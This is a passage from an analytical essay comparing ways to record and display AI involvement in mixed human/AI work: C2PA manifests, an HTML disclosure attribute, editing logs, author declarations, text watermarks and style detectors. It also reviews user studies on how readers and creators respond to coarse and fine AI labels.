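Each alteration in the clip has a start and an end, but the model's changes to the three rephrased sentences in the article under it don't. When a model rephrases a sentence, it may keep the reporter's facts, her verb and half her word order, so the same twenty words contain both her work and the model's.

Text also loses its provenance information more easily than video does. If someone copies a paragraph of the article into an email, the article's metadata normally doesn't come with it.

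The idea and the wording of a sentence can also have different authors. Suppose the model suggests asking whether the protest had a permit, and the reporter looks it up and writes the sentence herself. The model influenced the story but chose none of its words. If she writes her notes in Portuguese and the model translates them, the model chooses the English words but the ideas are hers. A method that examines only the wording will detect the model's contribution to the translation but not its suggestion about the permit.

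To compare the methods, assume that the model wrote sentences 4 and 5 and rephrased sentences 7, 8 and 9, and that each of the ten sentences is 25 tokens long.

### Signed records for documents and plain text

If the site publishes the article as a PDF or a web page, it can attach a C2PA manifest that locates the passages. One entry could record that a tool added sentences 4 and 5, with the source type "Created using Generative AI", and another that a tool edited sentences 7 to 9, with "Edited using Generative AI". C2PA has standard actions for adding and translating text but not for rephrasing it, so the tool would have to use the general action "edited".

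Plain text is harder, because there is no file to hold the manifest. C2PA hides the manifest among the characters instead. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain the method in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one invisible character.

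A manifest of 10 kilobytes would add about 10,000 invisible characters to an article with fewer than 1,500 visible ones. They should survive copying and pasting, but the method has several weaknesses:

- Constable and Hadley point out that it breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, although they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.
- The hidden characters go at the end of the text, so someone who copies only sentences 4 and 5 leaves the record behind.
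- The hard binding covers the text, so a corrected typo breaks it.
- A text may contain only one hidden manifest. The checking code in Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* reports an error if it finds two.

The last weakness matters most for mixed text. An editor who pastes signed passages from two sources into one article gets a validation error instead of a record of both sources. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library for this method, C2PA recommends the method only when no other way of attaching a manifest is feasible.

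### A label on part of a web page

A web page is made of nested elements, such as sections, paragraphs and short spans of words, and a publisher could label each one. Weekly (2026) proposed this in January on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. His attribute, "ai-disclosure", can be set to "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" or "autonomous". Earlier proposals were coarser. For example, IETF's *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), a draft that has expired, would have put one statement on a server's entire response to a request.

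With Weekly's attribute, the article could look like this:

```
<article ai-disclosure="none">
  <p>Sentences 1 to 3.
     <span ai-disclosure="ai-generated">Sentences 4 and 5.</span></p>
  <p>Sentence 6.
     <span ai-disclosure="ai-assisted">Sentences 7 to 9.</span>
     Sentence 10.</p>
</article>
```

Sentence 6 has no value of its own. If the attribute works like HTML's `lang`, the sentence inherits "none" from the article around it. Inheritance saves typing, but software that reads only the outermost value would wrongly report that the article involved no AI. The publisher could label the whole article "ai-assisted" instead, but would then have to mark each of the reporter's own sentences "none".

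The value "ai-assisted" is also very broad. It fits sentence 7 whether the model rewrote the whole sentence or replaced one adjective, and it could fit the sentence about the permit too.

Weekly describes the attribute as a voluntary declaration that complements C2PA's cryptographic checks. Anyone can write "none" on a generated paragraph, and the label disappears when a reader copies the words as plain text. The attribute is still the easiest way to label single sentences, because a publisher only has to add a few characters to the page.

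The proposal is at an early stage. W3C's AI Content Disclosure Community Group held its first call on 11 May 2026 and scheduled another for 8 June, with disclosure levels and granularity still on the agenda. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and W3C doesn't endorse a group's work by hosting it. In August the blog shkspr.mobi noted little public progress.

Publishers can already use coarser tools. One add-on for Drupal, the website system, records AI involvement in nine grades, from "human_only" to "ai_deepfake". It grades each translation separately, so a site could grade the reporter's Portuguese article as human and the model's English version differently. It doesn't grade individual passages within an article.

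### Logs of who wrote what

A writing program can record, as the reporter works, which words she types, which she pastes and which suggestions she accepts. For sentences 4 and 5, the log would show text from the model inserted where there had been none. For sentence 7, it would show her draft, her request to rephrase it and the model's version.

The log can also measure the degree of editing, which no other method here does directly. If the model changed 10 of the 25 tokens in sentence 7, software can compare the two versions and report that 40% of them changed. A newsroom that doesn't want to log every keystroke could save the draft before and after each use of the model and get the same figure.

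The log records only what happens inside the program. If the reporter retypes a chatbot's answer from her phone, the log will attribute it to her. Text pasted from another program has no history unless that program also kept one. A log of every deleted phrase is also unpleasant for a reporter to hand over, especially if her early drafts name a source.

The company that runs the model could also keep a log. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes this optional and suggests that logging may suit text better than fingerprinting. But it limits such logs to the system's output, so the company could confirm that its model produced sentences 5 and 7, but not that the reporter had supplied a draft of sentence 7, because that draft was in the prompt.

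A record that includes the prompt would solve this. In *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, Egami and Hamasaki (2026) built a system that attaches the prompt and the model's name and settings to each output, and signs them together. The instruction "rephrase these three sentences" would then stay with the result. The signed record covers a whole output, so someone would still have to link it to the three sentences in the finished article. Egami and Hamasaki also admit that publishers have little reason yet to release this information, since the benefits go mostly to people who reuse the text.

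### Declarations by the author

The author can also declare what AI did, and academic publishing has the most experience with this. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, publishers, universities and research funders mostly agree that authors should disclose relevant AI use, but their policies seldom give authors the vocabulary to do so precisely. Guidance from IEEE, the engineering society, goes further than most by requiring authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain the level of use.

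The proposal would replace a single scale with several separate descriptions, called facets. The basic version has three facets, Form, Generation and Evaluation. The extended version adds Intent, Control and Traceability, which covers whether anyone kept the prompts, logs and drafts. The facets are separate because they vary independently. For example, an expert may have checked an AI-generated paragraph line by line, while a paragraph that the AI only corrected may not have been checked at all.

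An author could use these facets to declare the model's suggestion about the permit, even though none of its wording appears in the article. But the smallest unit these facets can label is a paragraph. The article's second paragraph contains two sentences by the reporter and three that the model rephrased, so the label "rewritten by AI" would be wrong for two of its five sentences.

A longer form also takes more effort to fill in, though there is some evidence that authors tolerate this. The proposal cites DAISY, a form-based disclosure tool for academic writing. Its evaluation showed that structured questions can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. But academics have a professional reason to be careful, and a reporter on a deadline may tick the same boxes every time.

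### How a watermark hides in word choice

All of these records depend on someone keeping them. A text watermark is in the words themselves, so it can survive copying.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how word choice can carry a watermark. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one, such as "grey" and "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number decides between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The model may choose "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so a reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit it more often than expected by chance.

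A simplified version shows how the test works. Suppose the key gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, depending on the tokens before it. In text written without the key, about half of the tokens will score 1 by luck. Suppose that in watermarked text the figure is 65%. For a passage of *n* tokens, the test score is

*z* = (number of 1s − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

This is the distance from the chance result, measured in standard deviations. Here are the average results for passages of 200 tokens:

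| Passage | Expected 1s | *z* | Odds of a score this high by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| All generated | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Half generated, half human | 65 + 50 = 115 | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |

If the checker requires a score of at least 3, which about one in 740 unmarked passages reaches, she will catch roughly 90% of the fully generated passages and 18% of the half-human ones. A half-human passage scores half as high as a fully generated one of the same length, so it would need 800 tokens instead of 200 to reach 4.2.

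Human editing can spoil a larger share of the token scores than the share of words it changes. If each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, changing one token spoils up to five scores. Scattered changes to 10% of the tokens would leave about 59% of the scores intact (0.9 to the fifth power) and lower the generated passage's score from 4.2 to about 2.5.

The score also can't measure how much of a passage AI wrote. Anthropic explains that the watermark has no effect where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Newton's most famous work was called Principia". News reports are full of names, dates and figures. If facts determined half of the tokens in a fully generated passage, the passage would score 2.1 on average, the same as a freely worded passage that a human had written half of.

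### The EU's rules for text

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* takes some of these limits into account. Signatories normally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark for pictures, video, sound and text in a file such as a PDF. For free-form text, the code accepts a watermark alone, on the grounds that such text can't carry metadata. That reasoning evidently leaves out C2PA's invisible characters, which can carry metadata within the text.

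Watermarks are required only for outputs above 200 tokens, and the drafters acknowledge that they may be less reliable near that length than in very long texts. In the simplified example, a generated passage of 200 tokens passes comfortably only if nobody edits it. In the article, the model's two sentences have 50 tokens and the three rephrased sentences have 75. If the reporter requested the two sets separately, neither output would need a watermark. If she pasted in all 250 tokens and asked for a rewrite, the result would need one, even if the model changed only three sentences.

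The code's permission to limit text detectors to verified experts lasts only until better methods become the state of the art.

The code's rules for publishers also let a site label only the AI part of a text, so "AI" could appear beside sentences 4 and 5 alone. But the site has to know which part that is, and a watermark can't identify it. If an editor has properly reviewed the article, the site doesn't need a label at all.

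### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and committed to watermark the text of every Claude model launched from 2 August. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it announced this in an update to its help centre, the text carries no visible label, and users cannot turn the watermark off. After questions from users, Anthropic published a longer explanation on 14 August. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

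By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, including many released before August. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe. It contains nothing that identifies the user.

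Critics objected most to what the mark would imply about people who had only asked for help with their own writing, such as the non-native speakers in Masnick's complaint.

Anthropic explained on 14 August, before Masnick wrote, that proofreading leaves very little to detect. When Claude corrects only the grammar, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the mark can appear only in the few corrections. A model that copies a sentence makes almost no choices that could carry the mark. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the mark is at full strength. The complaint is therefore strong for writers who publish Claude's translations of their work, but weak for those who use it only to proofread.

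Anthropic says the mark can't settle such cases, because it can show that Claude was probably involved but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives an error rate or a minimum length, and an accused student would badly need both. At the simplified example's rate of one false alarm in 740, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag 13 or 14.

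Claude's detector is for now in private preview, open to groups including regulators, the media, researchers and educational organisations. It can read only Claude's mark, so a negative result doesn't rule out AI. Other companies use different keys and sometimes different methods, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio.

### Detectors without a key

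Detectors such as Pangram need no key or cooperation from the AI company. They look for patterns of style, such as frequent use of certain words and sentence structures. This makes them useful for estimating how common AI writing is across thousands of articles, as in the study that classed 42.7% of AI-assisted American newspaper articles as mixed, but it doesn't show that they can identify the AI-written sentences in a single article.

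The easiest version of that task is a text in which a person wrote the opening and a model continued it. In a ten-sentence text, that single switch can fall in only nine places. But if each sentence can be human, rephrased or generated, there are 59,049 possible patterns. The article switches four times, and its longest run by one author is three sentences. Runs that short were common in the hybrid texts that Zeng and colleagues examined. A three-sentence run gives a detector about 75 tokens of evidence before the author changes.

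The four-level scheme that separates low from high AI involvement describes the degree of AI help well, but the article contains human, rephrased and generated sentences, so a single grade for all of them would have to be an average.

Light polishing is even harder to detect, because a detector would have to infer the draft from the result to judge how much a model changed. A reporter with a plain style might write "The minister denied the claim on Tuesday" herself, and a model might produce the same sentence by polishing a clumsier draft, so no detector could tell the two apart.

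### Which method could sort the ten sentences?

Suppose the article was written with Claude and an eligible fact-checker runs the watermark test. She already suspects sentences 4 and 5, so she tests them alone. In the simplified example, their 50 tokens would score 2.1 on average. Sentences 7 to 9 would average 1.3 if the model freely chose half of their tokens. Each score varies by about 1 by chance, so she can learn almost nothing from the gap between them. The whole article would score about 1.7, well below the threshold of 3.

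If she doesn't know where to look, she could test all 55 runs of consecutive sentences. An unmarked run scores 2.1 or more about one time in 60, so she should expect about one such score even from an article that the reporter wrote entirely herself.

| Method | Can it separate the two written sentences from the three rephrased ones? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA textual regions | Yes, if the tool recorded both edits | Copying the words out of the file |
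| Element-level attribute | Yes, on the publisher's word | A false or missing value |
| Writing log with drafts | Yes, with the degree of change | Retyping or pasting from another program |
| AI company's output log | No, it shows only that the model produced all five | A missing prompt |
| Faceted declaration | Only by paragraph | Carelessness or dishonesty |
| Watermark | No | Short passages and edits |
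| Detector without a key | Only as a guess | Short runs and plain style |

Sentence 7 differs from sentence 5 in that the reporter had written a version of it before the model did. No one can establish this from the published text without her draft. A newsroom that wants fine labels on text should save the draft each time someone opens the model, then let the editing program fill in the attribute or the manifest from the differences between versions. The reporter could check the result in a few seconds and add the suggestion about the permit, which the program can't record if she got it from the chatbot on her phone.

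## What readers and creators make of coarse and fine labels

A viewer might not notice the label on the 60-second clip, or might notice it but misunderstand it. She might also understand it and still believe the wrong part of the story. She might trust the site less because it was honest about using AI, which would be unfair to the people who made the clip. Researchers have measured these outcomes in different experiments, mostly with whole headlines, pictures or articles, so the findings may not fully apply to a clip with three AI edits.

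### What people think "AI-generated" means

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments. In the first, 1,976 Americans in 2023 each saw 16 headlines with pictures, laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Some groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all or some of the AI-written headlines, and one group also saw it on headlines that people had written. Another group saw a "false" label on the false headlines. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how willing they were to share it.

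The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the "false" label. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label made people more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart. Ratings fell about as much for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI as for AI-written headlines labeled correctly. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so the text itself did not cause the drop.

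The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and the UK, tested what readers took the label to mean. Some groups first read a definition. When the definition said that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, the label did not lower ratings by a statistically significant amount. When the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell by 0.08 points on a six-point scale, about the same as the 0.10 points for a label with no definition. Readers who get no definition therefore seem to assume that AI did everything.

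That is a strong argument for saying more than "AI-generated" about the article under the clip, where the model wrote two sentences and rephrased three. But participants read their definition, answered a question about it and then saw it again, which few people will do for an icon in a feed. Removing the penalty also helps the reporter more than the reader, who still has no better way to tell whether the article is true.

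Both experiments used paid volunteers from an online panel. The 2025 study *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better. People who saw the label on a text rated it less accurate than people who saw no label, but the label had limited other effects. Some earlier experiments found no effect on credibility or quality, so the penalty probably exists but is small.

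### Which words people understand

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on labels. Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly linked "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found that all of them made people think AI had generated or edited the content. Trust in the label varied with the design, but none of the designs changed how much people engaged with posts.

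According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the European Commission found in tests that people recognised the EU's basic icon better when a word such as "modified" accompanied it. PPC Land reports an improvement on every measure. Neither summary gives the size of the improvement, the number of testers or their scores, so the result is weak support for any particular design.

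Recognising an icon is also easier than working out which part of the clip is synthetic. The reported finding is about a single word beside the icon, so it can't show whether a more specific label, such as "voice generated with AI", would work better still.

### The label as a shortcut to true or false

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels help people decide what to believe. They showed 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people in the EU and the US. The pictures were human-made or AI-generated and the claims were true or false, with six posts for each combination. One post, for example, paired an AI-generated picture with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

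A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and in a third group two of every six posts had the wrong labelling. For each post, participants decided whether they believed the claim. This table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group:

| Picture | Claim | Correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
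| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Participants apparently treated the label as a hint that the claim was false, and a missing label as a hint that it was true. This helped them judge false claims with AI pictures, but misled them about true claims with AI pictures and false claims with real photographs.

Labeling AI pictures had a small benefit. People correctly rejected false claims shown with these pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't.

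To measure judgement across all the posts, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and a *d′* of 0 means that someone can't tell true claims from false ones. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person of average caution in the study would believe roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). I read this as evidence that the labels didn't improve judgement overall, but not as proof that they damaged it.

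Of the people who saw the labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. Their confidence in their answers didn't change, and they relied on the labels just as much when a third of the labelling was wrong. They were also poor at spotting labelling errors. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% reported seeing unlabelled AI pictures.

The study's instructions told participants to look for false claims, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they wrote new captions for pictures from false posts. Those posts may have seemed odder than a newspaper's ordinary AI illustration, in which case the study would overstate how much doubt a label causes.

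### What a label does to everything without one

An incomplete list of AI edits could make viewers trust the rest of a clip more than they should. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in fact-checking, where people find items without a warning more credible when other items have one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

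The evidence is mixed on whether AI labels change how people judge unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found more belief in false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either experiment, but their result is compatible with a small effect. In the second experiment, the estimated change was a rise of 0.04 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.11. A rise of 0.11 would be as large as the fall that the label itself caused.

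The lack of an AI label may reassure people more on a photograph than on a headline, because many still treat photographs as evidence, while people know that anyone can type a headline.

An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that a mixture of human and AI texts itself raises suspicion. Participants all read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they thought the set included both human and AI profiles.

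A clip that is part phone footage and part AI is a mixture of that kind, but these experiments compared one post or profile with another, not the parts of a single work. No participant saw a video that labeled the missing sign and the generated scene but not the synthetic voice, and then had to decide whether the quotation was real. People would plausibly draw the same inference within a clip as they do across a feed. In February 2026, Young and colleagues asked for research on how people respond to a mix of content with and without provenance records, which covers part of the question.

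### Readers shown provenance records

There is less evidence on how viewers respond to provenance records than on how they respond to AI labels, though a record might be expected to help more because it comes with a signature and a history. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Feng and colleagues tested indicators like those of C2PA and found that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also warns that viewers may treat a credible record as proof that the content is true.

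This matters for studies that measure success by trust. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which C2PA labels increased trust in AI-generated images. More trust is an improvement only if the images deserved it. If the clip's valid manifest persuades viewers that the minister really spoke the quotation, they trust the clip more but judge it less accurately.

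Detail can also lower trust in a publisher who has done nothing wrong. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an earlier study of news disclosures that detailed AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers preferred the detail and checked sources more often, as careful readers should, so the disclosures arguably worked. But readers also reported less trust and subscribed less.

### Four ways to show who did what in an article

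Kusters and colleagues looked for a better display than a bare label. They asked ten designers and design students to sketch ways of showing how a journalist and an AI system had shared the work on an article. The sessions produced 69 designs, 29 static and 40 interactive, including bar charts, sliders, stamps and pop-ups. The researchers built working prototypes of four.

They then tested the prototypes on 32 readers in a laboratory, using two BBC stories on low-stakes subjects. For a "primarily human" version, ChatGPT wrote the headline and lightly edited the original text. For a "primarily AI" version, it wrote 400 words from the headline alone. Every reader saw all 16 combinations of the four versions and four displays while a camera tracked their eyes.

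| Display | What it showed | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A short account of what the model and the journalist did | Easier to understand than the chatbot | Worst at conveying the steps of the work |
| Role timeline | Icons of a person and a robot, in order of their work | Clear, with a good overview | Less depth than the chatbot |
| Task timeline | Five stages of production, with a sparkle where AI took part | Clear, and most often ranked first | Nine readers missed the details that appeared on hovering |
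| Chatbot | A menu of set questions and answers | Most informative, with the most depth | Hardest to understand, with the worst overview |

One reader thought the text looked "like a legal disclaimer", and eye tracking suggested that people scanned it. The researchers call the text the least effective display. That is fair for how it showed the steps of the process, but it gave a better overview than the chatbot. The four displays didn't differ significantly in readers' ratings of how well they conveyed who had contributed what.

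With all four displays, readers mostly recognised which articles were primarily human and which primarily AI, but the timelines skewed their answers. When a journalist had done most of the work, the odds that readers would attribute more of it to AI were 3.5 to 5 times as high with the role timeline as with the other displays. This was probably because the role timeline gave the robot and the person similar icons, whatever each had done. One reader said it suggested that the roles were "half half".

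The task timeline had the opposite effect on articles that AI had mostly written, leading readers to see more human involvement than they did with the text or the chatbot. This finding is weaker. The odds were about 2.6 to 2.9 times as high, but the confidence intervals ran from roughly 0.7 to more than 9, which includes no effect.

A display can give accurate information and still leave a wrong impression because of how it draws the human and AI shares. A site that wanted its article to look more human could choose the task timeline.

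The study can't show that any of these displays is better than a plain "AI" label, because no group saw one. It also tested only the extremes, while the article under the clip, with half of its sentences written or reworked by a model, falls in the middle. Readers of that article would need to know which sentences those were, but none of the displays marked individual passages. Study participants also couldn't overlook a display, since each one appeared under the article with a questionnaire beside it. On a real site, nearly everyone ignores the details behind a label, as Meta's figures showed.

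### Marking the altered area for viewers

LeeYouk tested labels on parts of an image with *Unspectacular Feed*, a prototype social media feed in which creators can draw around the areas that AI changed and say which technique they used and why. Viewers can open that record or switch to a mode that blurs the marked areas and puts the creator's explanation on top.

Fifteen viewers explored nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. Three posts had fully AI-generated images, three had real photographs altered with AI, and three had untouched photographs. The viewers then rated how comfortable they were with each disclosure and how much they trusted the image, on five-point scales.

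Viewers distinguished between being comfortable with a disclosure and trusting the image. A generated picture of a world leader scored 3.53 for comfort with the disclosure and 1.73 for trust, while a photograph of graves that AI had enhanced scored 3.87 for comfort and 3.47 for trust. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image, and ten of the fifteen viewers gave at least one such rating. This seems reasonable, since being honest about a fabricated picture doesn't make it any more real.

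One viewer also learned that AI could change details in a real photograph. Another said that the AI editing of the graves seemed unnecessary and made her trust the post a bit less. The researchers didn't test whether viewers' beliefs about the events became more accurate, so it's unclear whether her lower trust reflected better judgement or just distaste for AI.

The feed also ran a detector over every post, and 12 of the 15 viewers overestimated the combined system, believing it could identify AI content accurately. In the researchers' test, the detector caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of images AI had partly edited. The feed's detection panel showed the detector's measured accuracy, but viewers never saw the detector miss an AI image because the study used only AI images it had caught.

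The study had fifteen participants, too few to estimate how the public would behave, and a checklist prompted them to open the record. They also saw no version of the feed with a single "AI" label for comparison. Kusters and colleagues didn't include that comparison either, so neither study can show whether labels on parts work better than one label on the whole.

### Creators describe the same edit differently

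A fine label is only as good as the entries that a creator makes. LeeYouk also gave 15 creators the role of a magazine's editor-in-chief. They had to publish three images from reporters, whose emails explained how and why the reporter had used AI. All 15 creators received the same images and the same explanations, but they disclosed them in very different ways:

| Image | Marked almost all of it | Marked part of it | Marked nothing | Most common technique chosen |
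|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated airstrike | 6 | 3 | 6 | Scene simulation (9 of 15) |
| Radar site of uncertain origin | 4 | 8 | 3 | Scene simulation (8 of 15) |
| Real photograph of graves, enhanced | 4 | 4 | 7 | Colour recalibration (6 of 15) |

Only six people marked the whole generated image as generated, and four marked almost all of a real photograph. One creator chose "audio cleanup" for all three images. The radar image came with neither an original nor a chat log, but nine creators attached pictures to its record and three attached links to chats from the other tasks, so viewers who opened those records would have found false evidence added in good faith.

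The creators hadn't made the images themselves, and someone who had just painted out a sign would probably describe the edit better. But an editor who declares a freelancer's footage didn't make it either, and her entries could be just as unreliable. This is a good reason to let software fill in the areas and techniques and leave people to explain the purpose.

The purpose field was the most useful part of the form. In 33 of the 45 submissions, creators chose to show only the purpose over the marked area, while two showed only the technique. Six used the field to warn that the origin of the radar image was uncertain, which a list of techniques would not have let them do. For the clip, "sign removed to protect a resident" is the same kind of information, and C2PA can record it only in an optional description.

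The creators took a median of about 17 minutes to complete the task, or nearly six minutes an image, and seven of the 15 called it time-consuming. Eleven thought that the effort added credibility, but eight said that such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. A rule that requires this much detail might therefore change how people work as well as what they disclose, and those who found it too much trouble could stop declaring their use of AI.

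### The cost to people who disclose

Some creators don't disclose their use of AI because they think a coarse label would be unfair to them. In interviews before the main study, a woman who makes financial explainers for Instagram told LeeYouk that she hadn't disclosed using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. She considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that viewers do make that assumption.

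A more precise label might not solve her problem. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory. Of the 32 readers Kusters and colleagues studied, 15 wanted displays like these on news sites, but two said they might avoid outlets that disclosed AI use. As long as sites that disclose AI use lose readers to sites that hide it, more accurate labels will be fairer only to those whose audiences read them.

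### Whether a log can settle credit

An automatic record of the editing might spare creators from judging their own share of the work. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, tested this with Roop, a tool that records the activity in each region of an image. The user uploads a picture and chooses a mood, and the AI suggests edits to particular regions. The user can accept, reject or revise these edits, or brush over an area and type their own instruction.

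Twenty people from one large software company edited one image with Roop and another with a simpler version that only followed their instructions. Half had less than two years of image-editing experience. After each task of about 15 minutes, they rated their role in the creative decisions from 1 to 7.

Fourteen participants rated their contribution lower when AI had suggested the edits, four rated it higher and two gave the same score. The median rating was 4 with suggestions and 5 without (p = 0.046). The images, moods and results differed between the two tasks, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap. Some participants preferred the image to which they felt they had contributed less, so lower credit didn't necessarily mean less satisfaction.

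Participants then marked which parts of their Roop image were mainly theirs, mainly the AI's or shared. Only afterwards did they see Roop's heat map, which coloured each region by how much back-and-forth the tool had recorded. For a region where the AI had suggested edits, the score was

*c* = chat messages + previews + requests for similar options + 1 if the user rejected a suggestion + 1 if she applied one

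Roop then ranked the regions and coloured them by rank. Suppose a user sent two messages about the sky, previewed three versions and applied one, for a score of 6, and did the same for the sea with one fewer preview, for a score of 5. If these were the only two regions, the sky would get the warmest colour and the sea the coolest, so the map would greatly exaggerate a one-point difference.

The map always gave the warmest colour to regions the user had brushed herself, because she had chosen the area and written the instruction. Participants objected to this, including one who had asked for zombies but hadn't chosen what kind, and thought the map gave him too much credit. Eleven of the 20 made a similar distinction between asking for a change and deciding how it looked. The clip's editor would have the opposite complaint if she cared about credit for the missing sign. She decided to remove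 it, and the model generated the wall behind it. Both contributions apply to the same rectangle, so drawing it more precisely wouldn't separate them.

How much participants did was also a poor guide to how they assigned credit. One felt that repeated corrections showed how much of the work was his. Another kept correcting a road, gave up, and credited the result to the AI. By their own accounts, the two had put in similar effort.

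The log worked better as a memory aid. Six people reconsidered something after reading it. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, then remembered her own requests about how they should look and changed her mind. The person with the road also remembered a forgotten request but didn't change his answer. Some of the disagreement with the map may come from the researchers telling participants that its colours showed human and AI creative effort, when the score measured only activity.

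Sahni and colleagues conclude that a tool should keep the log and the creator's explanation of it as separate, linked statements. They showed the heat map only to the people who had made the images. No one has yet compared how viewers respond to "I asked for zombies and the AI designed them" and to a plain AI label, so we don't know whether the explanation would lead viewers to judge the creator more fairly.
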